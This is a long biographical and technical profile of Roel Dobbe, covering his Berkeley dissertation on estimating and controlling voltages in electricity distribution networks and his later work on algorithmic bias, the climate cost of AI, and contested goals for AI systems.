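# Roel Dobbe: from control engineering at Berkeley to sociotechnical AI at TU Delft

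## Education, career and present position

Roel Dobbe is a Dutch control engineer who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other algorithms behave inside organisations and public infrastructure. He is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where he directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 with a dissertation on electricity networks, then spent two years in New York at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. His research now covers energy systems, public administration and healthcare, and in all three he argues that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe or fair by looking at the software alone.

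### Control theory, feedback and sociotechnical systems

Dobbe trained in control theory, the engineering of systems that measure their own behaviour and adjust their actions to reach a goal. A household thermostat is a simple example. If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when its sensor measures a lower temperature and off once the room is warm enough. The heating changes the temperature that the sensor measures next. This loop, in which a system's effects become inputs that shape its next actions, is called feedback.

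A heater on a timer has no feedback. It runs from six to eight in the morning whether the day is mild or freezing, and whether or not a window is open. A thermostat corrects for the open window even though its designer never had to think about windows, which is a large part of why engineers rely on feedback. But the loop is only as good as its measurement. If the sensor is right above the radiator, the thermostat will hold 20 degrees at the sensor while the far side of the room stays cold.

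Suppose the thermostat hangs in the hallway of a rented building. The landlord has capped the setting, the tenant in the corner flat is cold, and the letting agency takes three weeks to answer a complaint. The device works as its maker intended. The explanation for the cold flat also has to cover where the landlord put the sensor, what the lease allows and how the agency handles complaints. A sociotechnical system consists of technology, the people who use it or feel its effects, and the institutions around it. The complaint is also a kind of feedback, since it carries information about the cold flat to someone who can act on it, but it is very slow.

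In his abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*, Dobbe writes that safety, fairness and justice are emergent properties, meaning that they arise from the interactions of technical, social and institutional elements and can only be understood there. "A knife cannot be safe, neither can an AI model." Taken literally, that goes rather far, since one can still find that one knife has a looser handle than another, or measure how often a model makes mistakes. But neither inspection is enough to predict whether someone will get hurt, because that also depends on who uses the knife or the model, and how.

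### Delft, Berkeley and New York

Dobbe earned a BSc in mechanical engineering in 2007 and an MSc in systems and control in 2010, both at TU Delft, before moving to electrical engineering for his doctorate. He did his master's thesis research at Berkeley as a visiting student in the Hybrid Systems Lab in 2009–2010, where, according to TU Delft, Alessandro Abate and Claire Tomlin guided his research. A hybrid system combines quantities that change smoothly with parts that switch, as when a thermostat turns the heating on or off while the temperature changes gradually.

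Before his PhD, he joined the Nationale DenkTank, a Dutch programme in which young graduates work on a social problem. There he studied trust in public institutions and citizens' participation in them. He then became a management consultant at A.T. Kearney's Amsterdam office, working on projects for utilities, healthcare organisations and financial firms.

In autumn 2013 he returned to Berkeley for a PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences. Tomlin advised him, with Duncan Callaway of the university's Energy and Resources Group as co-adviser. Alexandra von Meier was the other member of his dissertation committee. In *An Integrative Approach to Data-Driven Monitoring and Control of Electric Distribution Networks*, Dobbe (2018) thanks von Meier for challenging him to place his research in the practical setting of the people who operate local electricity grids.

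An undated TU Delft feature, *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, presents Dobbe's move from consultancy to Berkeley as a decision to investigate the social implications of data-driven technology. That fits the central question of his dissertation, which is how to use data-driven techniques in critical infrastructure "while safeguarding important values such as safety, privacy and social justice". It fits most of the chapters less well. Dobbe writes that the full question is too large for one dissertation and takes electricity distribution as his case, and most of the chapters are power engineering. One technical chapter deals with privacy, and a late one with bias and the limits of what designers can know. A conference biography from his New York years, MyData's *Roel Dobbe*, also lists cancer diagnosis and treatment among the subjects of his doctoral work, though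 the dissertation has no chapter on either.

During his doctorate, Dobbe also worked outside the university. In 2016 he was a data scientist at C3 IoT, a Silicon Valley software company whose customers included energy utilities. He built tools that made the company's machine-learning products easier to interpret and diagnose, and helped launch a platform on which customers could do their own data science without writing code. In 2017 he was a research affiliate in the Grid Integration Group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He worked there with Daniel Arnold on state estimation (inferring voltages across a network from a few measurements and a model) and decentralised learning for local grids, which are also two of the main subjects of his dissertation.

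In his last year at Berkeley, Dobbe founded a student organisation called GEESE (Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship around Computing and Engineering), though TU Delft gives the last part of the name as "in and around Engineering". It encouraged graduate students in any discipline who studied or developed technology to take a broader view of their own field and to work with people outside it. According to MyData, the group was connected to his wider aim of having engineers and computer scientists work more closely with social scientists and with the communities affected by their designs. Dobbe writes that the plan would not have been carried out without three friends.

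He had also represented EECS Peers, a group in his department that tried to build a more supportive culture for graduate students. TU Delft lists him as receiving the Demetri Angelakos Memorial Achievement Award in the same period, which Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department gives to graduate students who, besides doing their research, go out of their way to help their colleagues.

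From 2018 to 2020 Dobbe was one of the first postdoctoral researchers at AI Now, then part of New York University, where he wrote about bias, the climate impact of AI and who decides what an AI system should aim for. He then returned to Delft to join the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, which brings engineers together with people who study governance and ethics. It was an unusual choice for a control engineer, but Dobbe told TU Delft that it was only logical, because his control background and the faculty's sociotechnical approach complement each other.

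### Rank, laboratory and board seat

TU Delft's research portal lists Dobbe as an assistant professor. Dobbe (2025) calls himself a "tenured Senior Assistant Professor" in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from February of that year. This is consistent with the university's listing. In the Netherlands an assistant professor can hold a permanent post, though American readers tend to associate the title with someone still waiting for tenure. Dutch universities also have two grades of the position, and "senior" presumably means the upper one. In Dutch usage, "professor" refers to the holder of a chair. A 2026 conference biography, PublicSpaces' *Roel Dobbe*, uses that word in its text, but the page's heading has "Assistant Professor", so there is no good reason to read the looser title as a promotion.

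The Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab develops principles and practices for analysing, designing and governing algorithms in the settings where people use them. It works mainly in public services, energy and healthcare. Dobbe says the lab's motive is the growing role of algorithms in unsafe or unjust outcomes, which often fall on marginalised communities. The lab draws on control theory and system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system.

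Some of the research takes place inside organisations, where PhD and master's students observe which policies and regulations apply, which systems the staff use, and where public values conflict. Dobbe and a master's student, for instance, examined the Wajong, a Dutch disability benefit for young people. Eligibility depends on both fully automated decisions and human decisions supported by algorithms. Dobbe told TU Delft that the danger for recipients is greatest when one organisation changes its algorithm without checking the effects elsewhere. A change that seems harmless to the tax administration might disrupt a benefit that the employee insurance agency or the social insurance bank administers.

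This is the problem of the cold flat on a national scale. Each agency can monitor its own software and find nothing wrong, because the harm appears in another agency's decisions and the first agency may have no way to hear about it. Dobbe describes the mechanism but gives no figure for how many people it has hurt. Still, the case helps explain why he thinks testing each algorithm separately would miss something.

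Íñigo de Troya wrote his PhD at the lab under Dobbe, Neelke Doorn and Virginia Dignum. In August 2026 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, where, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Íñigo de Troya*, he works with Luc Rocher in the Synthetic Society Lab. His research has dealt with risk prediction in public employment services, the registers in which cities list their algorithms, and ways of letting people outside government help to map an AI system. This work is close to the Delft programme, and he still shares its interest in what regulators could learn from the history of safety science. De Troya, Sem Nouws and Anouk Wolters appear as Dobbe's co-authors in the publication list on TU Delft's *R.I.J. (Roel) Dobbe PhD BSc*.

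Separately from his university post, Dobbe sits on the board of PublicSpaces. *Roel Dobbe*, his speaker biography for the privacy and data protection conference CPDP, describes PublicSpaces as a Dutch foundation of more than forty public and civil society organisations that want an internet free of dependence on "commercial extraction".

### Claims of policy influence

Dobbe claims in his biographies that his results informed the environmental assessments in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the development of the Dutch algorithm watchdog. Nearly the same sentence appears in his 2025 brief, on the university's research portal and on conference pages, so the repetition adds no independent support. CPDP makes the claim much broader by omitting the environmental assessments and writing simply "the European AI Act". In a feature, TU Delft describes him as "involved in the creation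 of" both the watchdog and the national algorithm register, and credits his group with bringing systems thinking to a consortium on public control of algorithms that the interior ministry supports.

The Dutch coalition agreement of December 2021 promised a watchdog that would check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. The promise followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The interior ministry worked out the details during 2022 and reported on them to parliament that December in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022).

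The ministry commissioned scenarios from a consultancy, met nine regulators in October, and held four expert sessions on 24 and 30 November. The experts favoured a body that would help existing regulators cooperate, look for risks that cut across sectors, and explain how the rules apply in practice. There was little support for a new complaints desk, partly because citizens already face so many. The government largely followed this advice. It placed the watchdog inside the Dutch data protection authority from January 2023, with a budget of €1 million in the first year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026.

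Scientists took part in the November sessions, but the ministry's account lists participants by type and does not name them. It is consistent with Dobbe's claim but does not confirm it. The coalition had decided to have a watchdog eleven months before the experts met, so anyone who advised at that stage could influence its tasks but not whether it would exist. One finding in the letter, that an algorithm's impact depends largely on the context of its use, closely matches what Dobbe argues. Many other people argue this too, and the resemblance does not show where the ministry got the idea.

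There is less evidence of influence on the AI Act. Dobbe co-wrote a report on AI and climate change in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the law, so it could have had some influence. The only other evidence is his own statement.

His advisory work for the city of Rotterdam is better documented. An undated municipal document, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Leden Algorithm Advisory Board*, lists him as one of five members of the city's advisory board on algorithms. Albert Meijer, a professor of public innovation at Utrecht University, chaired the board, and the other members worked on law, ethics and the design of AI. The document does not show which of the board's recommendations the city adopted.

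## The dissertation: running electricity networks with few measurements

A distribution network is the local part of the electricity grid, which carries power from substations to customers. For decades, engineers could size its cables for the highest demand they expected over the next forty years or more and then largely leave it alone. Power flowed one way, and the voltage fell steadily from the substation to the last house. If the voltage was acceptable at both ends when demand peaked, it was acceptable everywhere in between.

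Rooftop solar panels undermine this. On a sunny afternoon a street can produce more power than it uses, and the surplus flows back towards the substation and raises the voltage there in the street. A few hours later the panels stop, people plug in their cars, and the voltage drops. American utilities have to keep the voltage within 5% of 120 volts, but with so few sensors they often can't tell which streets are close to the limits. According to Dobbe, many respond with cautious caps on solar panels and electric cars, which slows the move to renewable energy.

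In the technical chapters, Dobbe narrows the dissertation's central question about safety, privacy and social justice to how well an operator can run a network with few sensors and without collecting more household data than necessary. Early conversations with network operators convinced him that customer data might be unavailable to them, so privacy was a practical constraint on the engineering as well as a value to protect.

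Most of the methods rely on a simplified formula for the voltage difference between two neighbouring points on a line, m and n:

V_m² − V_n² ≈ 2(rP + xQ)

Here r is the line's resistance and x is its reactance, its opposition to changes in alternating current. P is the real power flowing from m to n, which runs appliances. Q is the reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work but still affects the voltage. When solar panels make P negative, the voltage at n rises above the voltage at m. The inverter that connects the panels to the grid can cancel the rise by drawing reactive power. The formula ignores losses in the line, which makes it slightly inaccurate but much easier to compute with.

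### Estimating voltages from a forecast and a few sensors

Operators of the high-voltage grid have long used state estimation to infer voltages that they do not measure. The usual method, weighted least squares, finds the voltages that best fit the readings, giving more weight to more reliable sensors. It needs more readings than unknown voltages. A local network may have two sensors and well over a hundred unknowns, so countless combinations of voltages would fit the readings perfectly. Engineers usually make up for the missing readings by treating forecasts as measurements.

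Dobbe starts from the forecast and uses the sensors to correct it. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the demand at each point from past data, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The voltage formula turns the predicted demands into predicted voltages. It also shows how the errors in different places go together, since the forecasts for two houses on the same cable will tend to be too high or too low at the same moment. Then the live readings come in, and each unmeasured voltage gets a Bayesian update, which is a revision of a prior expectation in the light of new evidence:

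new estimate = forecast + C × (actual readings − forecast readings)

C is the covariance between the unmeasured and the measured voltages, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the measured ones. With one sensor, if the forecast errors at a house halfway along the cable are usually half as large as those at the sensor, a reading 4 volts below the sensor's forecast lowers the estimate for that house by 2 volts. If the errors at another house are unrelated to those at the sensor, its forecast doesn't change, even if it is wrong.

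Dobbe first tested the method on a modified version of the IEEE 37-node feeder, a model network that power engineers use to compare methods. He filled it with real household data and placed nine voltage sensors. At points without a sensor, the forecast alone had a typical error of up to 20% of the nominal voltage, which the correction reduced to at most 2%. Because the legal band is 5% either way, an error of 20% makes the forecast useless for checking compliance, while an error of 2% leaves the estimate of some use. Where the forecast was already within about 1%, the correction added little, because the simplified voltage formula itself has errors of about that size.

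Across the network the error fell by 60% on average, partly because the forecast had been so bad. To make the test hard, Dobbe gave the Gaussian process only poor historical data and the date and time.

The field test took place in Rijsenhout, a village near Amsterdam where the network operator Alliander was trying out a shared neighbourhood battery. The power line served 34 households. Twelve of them provided minute-by-minute data on their power use, and Dobbe divided the remaining demand equally among the other 22. Only the transformer at the top of the line and the battery at the end had voltage sensors. Alliander's records did not show which of the cable's three phases supplied each house, so he had to model the line as if it had a single phase.

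At the battery, the corrected voltages were much closer to the real ones than the forecast was, especially when the voltage strayed far from normal, which is when an operator most needs to know it. Dobbe again gives an average error reduction of 60%, this time for all the connection points on the line. It is hard to see how he established this, since nobody measured the voltage between the transformer and the battery. He also counts the battery as one of the two live sensors, but doesn't explain how he kept its readings out of the estimate he checked against them. The test is good evidence that the method can run on a utility's real, incomplete records, but weaker evidence of how accurate the estimates were at individual homes.

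Werner van Westering of Alliander made it possible to try the method on a real network. Daniel Arnold, Callaway, Tomlin and Stephan Liu, a student whom Dobbe advised, also worked on this part. The paper version, *Linear Single- and Three-Phase Voltage Forecasting and Bayesian State Estimation* (Dobbe, van Westering and colleagues, 2018), followed a first conference paper from 2016. It states that the method outperforms weighted least squares, whereas the error figures in the dissertation compare it only with the uncorrected forecast.

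The same work became a chapter of van Westering's TU Delft thesis, *Linear simulation of large scale regional electricity distribution networks and its applications* (2021), and Dobbe sat on the committee. In the thesis, van Westering also used the Rijsenhout battery to show that well-planned charging can relieve an overloaded line, and he simulated Alliander's entire low- and medium-voltage grid, which has 22 million cable segments. Dobbe wrote in 2018 that Alliander was building state estimation into its critical calculations.

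### Local rules for solar inverters

An operator that can estimate the voltages still needs a way to change them. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing power settings that best meet a goal, such as low cost, within the grid's limits. Solving it in real time takes a central computer that collects readings from the whole network and sends a setting back to every inverter, and few local networks have the communication links for that. A cheaper option is to have each inverter follow a fixed rule based on its own voltage. But somebody has to tune every rule, and the rules together are not guaranteed to keep the network within its limits.

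Dobbe's method does the central calculation in advance. He takes historical demand and solar data for the network and works out, for each moment, which setting the central computer would have chosen for every inverter. For each inverter, he then uses regression to fit a formula that predicts these settings from local demand, solar output and the inverter's spare capacity, together with their squares and products. Once the formula is in place, the inverter needs no communication.

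This is feedforward control: the inverter responds to outside conditions without measuring the result of its own action. A heating system that adjusts to an outdoor thermometer works the same way, and it doesn't respond when somebody opens a window. Dobbe deliberately leaves the local voltage out of the formula because the inverter changes that voltage. If voltage were an input, each action would alter the next input in ways that the historical data do not contain, and he would have to show that the resulting feedback loop is stable. The drawback of leaving it out is that if the formula gives a poor setting, the inverter can't detect the resulting voltage and correct it.

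The main simulation used a model of a real line in Arizona with 129 connection points, and 330 days of household data from Austin, Texas. Dobbe put solar panels at a random half of the 53 points with demand. To get training examples, he solved the central problem of keeping voltages steady and losses low 2,500 times. He then tested the learned rules on data from 4 July 2014, which he had kept out of the training data. Without any inverter control, and with the older voltage regulators out of use, the voltage fell below the legal limit in the evening. It also fell below the limit when the inverters ran at a fixed ratio of real to reactive power. With the learned rules, it stayed close to nominal. The result was at most 1.6% worse than the central optimum, and 0.15% worse on average.

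The rules differed considerably by location. An inverter at the far end of the line mostly matched the reactive power used by customers at its own connection point. One near the substation mostly ran at whatever capacity it had left, because much more power flowed past it. Deriving both rules by hand would be difficult, which is a fair argument for learning them from data.

Two further simulations had different goals. In one, 20 controllable sources with a combined capacity of 80 kilowatts supplied a cluster of heavy users on the same line, and the line drew nothing from the substation whenever its net demand was below that capacity. In the other, the learned rules evened out the voltages of the three phases on a small test network but slightly increased the imbalance on one branch.

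Dobbe acknowledges that the rules depend on the past data used to train them, so a new block of houses or many more electric cars can make them out of date. He suggests simulating the changes that planners expect and retraining the rules from time to time. He also has no proof that the network stays stable when the inverters apply their rules repeatedly, since the central problem treats each moment separately. All voltages stayed within their limits in the simulation, but regression does not enforce those limits, and he leaves backup safety controllers to future work. The number of inverters also differs between chapters, with 27 in one and 53 in the next, though both give the same 1.6% and 0.15% for a 129-point network.

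Sondermeijer and colleagues presented the first version of the idea in 2016. The later paper, *Towards Distributed Energy Services* (2018), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* in 2020, according to the publication database CSAuthors.

### How much local information is enough

A gap of 1.6% on one network does not reliably predict the gap on another, so Dobbe worked with David Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin to find a general limit on how well local rules can do. *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), their paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats the problem as one of compression. The ideal setting for an inverter depends on the state of the entire network, but the inverter's own measurements capture only a small part of that state, just as a compressed photograph keeps only part of the original. Rate distortion theory, a branch of information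 theory, gives the smallest possible error for a given amount of retained information.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A calculation cannot add information that its input lacks, so an inverter's setting cannot share more information with the ideal setting than its local measurements do. This sets a minimum error for any machine-learning model that computes the setting from those measurements.

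When all the quantities follow bell curves, the smallest possible mean squared error is exactly the variance of the ideal setting multiplied by (1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the local measurement and the ideal setting. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. At 0.5, the best rule responds only weakly to the measurement, so it stays close to the average setting.

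If the local measurements are too poor, the inverter can receive readings from a few other points. The paper's theorem shows that, for a given number of extra readings, the floor is lowest with the set that, combined with the local readings, provides the most information about the ideal setting. A nearby point may be a bad choice if its readings mostly duplicate the local ones. On a small test network, one well-chosen extra reading reduced the error for one inverter by 29%. In the simulation with the cluster of heavy users, all 20 sources did best with a reading from one of the same three points, all among those users, so an operator could serve the whole group with three sensors.

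The theorem compares only the floors, and a particular regression may not reach them. The floor also measures how closely a rule imitates the central solution, which is slightly different from how well it runs the network. Dobbe concedes that the best purely local rules might be completely different from the central ones.

### Privacy and what it costs

Some problems do require the participants to communicate. In distributed optimisation, the owners of batteries or solar panels each repeatedly solve a small part of the problem and exchange results until their solutions are consistent. These messages can reveal when someone is at home or what price an owner has negotiated with the utility. Dobbe addresses this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what shared results can reveal about any one participant's data, usually achieved by adding noise.

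The definition compares two versions of one participant's private data. Any set of messages an outsider might observe may be at most e^ε times as probable under one version as under the other. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1, so the messages hardly help the outsider tell the versions apart. When ε is 1, it is about 2.7. In *Customized Local Differential Privacy for Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization*, Dobbe, Pu and colleagues (2018) let each participant add noise to its own messages and choose its own ε. Most earlier methods set one ε for everyone and protected either the participants' goals or their constraints, whereas this method protects both.

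With the same amount of noise in every round, the privacy loss is

ε = ΘK/σ

K is the number of rounds and σ is the size of the noise. Θ, the sensitivity, is the largest change in a participant's solution that can result from a change in its private data, up to an agreed distance. More rounds give an outsider more messages to study, so ε goes up, and more noise brings it down. But noise also makes the solution worse. After K rounds, the expected loss compared with the optimum is at most

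4M(G² + σ²)/(ρ²K)

where M is the number of participants, G is the largest size that a participant's solution can have, and ρ measures how sharply curved the problem is. For a given network, the bound is therefore proportional to (G² + σ²)/K.

If a designer doubles both the rounds and the noise, the two changes cancel in the first formula and ε stays the same. If σ was 0.1G to begin with, the bound roughly halves, from 1.01 to 0.52 (in units of G² divided by the original K). If σ was already equal to G, the bound rises by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5. For a fixed ε, the bound is lowest when σ equals G, and adding rounds beyond that point raises it. Strictly, σ is the scale of the noise in the first formula and its standard deviation in the second. For the Laplace noise that Dobbe uses, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale, so the bound is actually lowest when the scale is about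 0.7G.

The amount of privacy depends on ε. In discussing the trade-off, Dobbe calls values of up to 100 reasonable, but at 100 the two probabilities can differ by a factor with 44 digits, so the definition rules out almost nothing. Nobody can calculate Θ efficiently except in some simple cases, so he estimates it by trying many random examples and taking the largest result. The true value may be higher, in which case the real privacy loss is higher too.

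In the electricity example, the private data are the prices that owners have agreed with the utility and their available capacity. A rival could use either to bid strategically. The owners still send their consumption and generation to a central computer that Dobbe assumes they can trust. This arrangement protects commercial secrets from competitors, but it does much less to stop the network operator from learning when a household is at home.

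Noise makes the solution worse, so a network can tolerate only a limited total amount, and someone has to decide who gets how much. Dobbe considers equal shares of noise, equal levels of ε, and auctions in which owners bid for privacy. He points out that an auction would favour people with more money, and suggests dividing the noise proportionally or giving everyone a guaranteed minimum. Social justice, the third value in his central question, affects the design more directly here than anywhere else in the technical chapters.

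Ye Pu, Jingge Zhu, Kannan Ramchandran and Tomlin worked with Dobbe on the privacy method, and a version for optimal power flow appeared at a European smart-grid conference in 2020. Other researchers have kept working on the conflict between privacy and accuracy. *Locally Differentially Private Distributed Online Learning with Guaranteed Optimality* (2023), for example, deals with systems that keep learning as new data arrive. Forecasting models have improved a great deal since 2018, so the 60% and 1.6% figures don't show how Dobbe's methods would compare with the alternatives in 2026. CSAuthors lists no new work by him on these methods after 2020. The next paper on electricity networks in its list, from 2024, reviews what fairness means when a local grid is too full to serve everyone.

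## Bias, climate and contested goals: the work around AI Now

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute, were leading it when Dobbe arrived. Its researchers studied court cases over government algorithms, the labour and raw materials behind a smart speaker, and ways for public agencies to assess automated systems. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists four research areas, including safety and critical infrastructure. That area is the obvious fit for a power engineer like Dobbe, but the report does not link its ten authors to particular areas.

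Dobbe helped write the AI Now Institute's annual reports for 2018 and 2019. *AI Now 2019 Report* by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) lists its sixteen authors in almost alphabetical order, so his second place does not indicate a leading role. The report covers tenants, students and technology workers who campaigned against uses of AI that they considered dangerous. He had not left power engineering altogether, since the institute lists the paper on local rules for solar inverters among its publications for August 2019.

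### Bias as a problem of knowledge and of feedback

The bias chapter near the end of the dissertation also exists as a short paper, *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, which Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) wrote for a workshop in Stockholm. Of Dobbe's co-authors, Sarah Dean worked in his department at Berkeley, Thomas Krendl Gilbert in the rhetoric department and Nitin Kohli in the School of Information.

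Dobbe and colleagues use a classification of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through its data, for example when an employer trains a hiring model on years of prejudiced decisions. Technical bias arises when designers turn human affairs into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, for instance when the users or their values change. According to Dobbe and colleagues, research on fairness in machine learning had concentrated on pre-existing bias, which suits statistical analysis of a data set. Analysing the other two kinds requires some knowledge of the setting.

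The authors treat technical bias as a problem of epistemology, the study of what people can know and what justifies their beliefs. Designers have to make several choices that cannot be settled from the data alone. They choose a scale of measurement. When Netflix replaced star ratings with likes, for example, it stopped recording how much someone had liked a film. They also choose a model, and any model with a limited number of parameters discards part of what it describes. Dobbe had used the same idea of compression to find how well an inverter can do with local measurements. Designers also choose the labels, and may use arrests to stand in for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest. Finally, they decide which errors matter most.

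The last choice is a value judgement even when the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a court uses a model to predict reoffending in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in B, 4 of them wrongly. The model is equally accurate for both groups by these two measures, but it wrongly flags a fifth of the people in A who would not have reoffended and only a twentieth of those in B, a rate four times as high for A. Unless the model is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, no engineer can make all three measures equal.

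Dobbe and his co-authors describe emergent bias as a feedback effect. Their main example is predictive policing, in which a department sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, the patrols record more crimes there, and the department then sends more patrols because of the new records.

A small difference due to chance can start this. In an invented city that makes 100 restaurant inspections a year, one restaurant in ten breaks the rules, in both the north and the south. In the first year the city makes 50 inspections on each side and, by chance, finds 6 violations in the north and 4 in the south. It then starts sending 80 inspections a year to whichever side has more violations on record. In an average year, inspectors will now find 8 violations in the north and 2 in the south. After three years the record stands at 22 to 8, and the city still sends most of its inspections north.

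Every entry in that record is accurate, so cleaning the data would not help. Dividing violations by inspections would help, because 22 violations in 210 inspections and 8 in 90 are nearly the same rate. Police records are harder to correct this way because nobody counts the crimes an officer might have noticed on a different street.

Dobbe had avoided such a loop with inverters by leaving the voltage out of the formula, but a police department that wants to predict crime can't so easily leave out crime records. Dobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing from closed-loop identification, methods for modelling a system while a controller is already steering it. They concede that society is harder to model than an aircraft or a power grid, because outside events such as economic changes affect the results and the effects can take a long time to appear.

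The paper has no experiment or worked-out model of its own, so its value lies in how it frames the problem. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) cites it and goes further by sorting the loops into types.

The practical advice is for designers to keep an open record of known biases, find out from users and affected people which values are at stake, and examine how their own background shapes the way they see a problem. This depends on the designer's goodwill and on an employer who allows time for it. Five months later, Dobbe joined Whittaker and colleagues in taking a tougher position. They argue that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on software development without accountability structures to back them. They call for outside audits and for communities to have the right to reject facial recognition.

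### The climate cost of AI

The 2018 report also recommended a full account of what goes into an AI system, including its energy use. Dobbe and Whittaker (2019) took up that subject in *AI and Climate Change*, an article for policymakers published in October 2019, a month after workers from 12 technology companies joined a global climate strike.

Dobbe and Whittaker take their main figure from Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, who estimated that the technology sector would cause 3.0–3.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, about as much as aviation. The sector's share could reach 14% by 2040 if data traffic and storage kept growing exponentially. Data centres would account for 45% of the sector's 2020 emissions, or roughly 1.5% of the world total. AI is only part of what data centres do, and Dobbe and Whittaker do not estimate how large a part.

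Dobbe and Whittaker cite two figures for AI itself. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing almost elevenfold a year. Emma Strubell and her co-authors had estimated that an automated search that tried out many versions of a large language model caused 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, about as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Dobbe and Whittaker present this as the emissions from training one model, but training a single version once would have caused far lower emissions.

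The wider estimates are also weak. Belkhir and Elmeligi had to estimate the energy use of data centres in 2018 from 2008 data, because companies had published so little since. Dobbe and Whittaker acknowledge this and make it their first argument for compulsory disclosure. All their figures predate the spread of chatbots and AI agents, so they don't show how much energy AI uses in 2026.

They also warn of the rebound effect, in which a more efficient service attracts extra use that offsets some or all of the saving. One study of ride-sharing in Paris found that this cancelled 68–77% of the expected cut in carbon dioxide. Their evidence for computing is cruder. Between 1997 and 2017, internet traffic grew by a factor of 1.7 million, while chip efficiency doubled every two years, a total gain of about a thousandfold. Taken at face value, this would mean that energy use rose well over a thousandfold,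 whereas Belkhir and Elmeligi estimate that the sector's share of emissions a little more than doubled between 2007 and 2020.

The other half of the argument is about what customers do with AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were marketing their services to oil and gas companies, with offers such as "Predicting the Next Oil Field in Seconds with Machine Learning". A 2015 study in *Nature* had found that a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80% of coal reserves must stay unused until 2050 to keep warming below 2 °C. A service that speeds up drilling would work against that goal even if its data centres ran entirely on wind power. The sales material is good evidence of what the companies wanted to sell, but the article has no estimate of how much extra oil anyone extracted as a result.

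The companies it criticises include Dobbe's former employer C3 IoT, which had started out helping the move to renewable energy but by then worked for Shell and Baker Hughes. He thanks a colleague there in his dissertation for taking him on, but the article doesn't mention his connection to the company. It also barely covers AI that might reduce emissions, although much of his PhD had been about that. The later paper *The AI Gambit* considers both the benefits and the harms of AI for the climate, and also finds that the carbon footprint of AI research can be significant.

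The most specific of the seven recommendations is that regulators should require companies to publish their full energy use and emissions, broken down so that customers can see the effect of their own computing. Dobbe and Whittaker also want governments to account for the whole supply chain, judge companies by absolute energy use as well as efficiency, and estimate the climate effects of AI in fields such as transport and agriculture. They propose regulating to curb the use of AI in fossil fuel extraction and ending the use of surveillance technology that harms climate refugees.

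The article's remaining recommendation is that the European Commission combine its technology and climate policies, and it names the two commissioners responsible, Timmermans and Vestager.

### Who decides what "safe" means

Even if a company published all its emissions and corrected every feedback loop, people might still disagree about what its system is for. Dobbe worked on this problem with Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, an industrial engineer. The first version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) begins with a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs and got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company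 recommended for such a high-risk task.

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones, and an engineer can measure that trade-off precisely. But the measurement doesn't settle whether the police should use the service. Amazon judged the service by whether it worked as its designers and customers had agreed, while the ACLU was thinking of people who had no part in that agreement and might have to clear their names after a false match.

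Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a longer paper with the same title, distinguish between uncertainty, where people have a definite goal that the designer can learn more about through observation, and indeterminacy, where people have never agreed on a goal, so there is none to discover. They use this distinction to criticise value alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that learn what people want. Stuart Russell, for example, proposes that a machine should begin uncertain about human preferences and infer them from behaviour.

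They also use an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Many AI systems maximise an objective function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose someone can't choose between a quiet flat and one close to friends. If the two were exactly equal, taking ten euros off one rent would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Representing this takes two separate scores instead of one, and somebody still has to choose between the flats.

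Chang developed the idea of parity for one person weighing up options. Dobbe and colleagues knowingly extend it to groups with different interests and unequal power, but it fits these cases less well. The ACLU, for example, thought one of the two views of Rekognition was unacceptable, not on a par with the other. When each side has already made up its mind, the difficulty is political, and parity explains less of it than the paper's title suggests.

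### Three views of vagueness and four places to object

The authors classify existing answers using an old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number, even if nobody knows it. The authors connect this view with preference learning, which assumes that enough data about behaviour will reveal what people want. Preference learning works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it amounts to surveillance.

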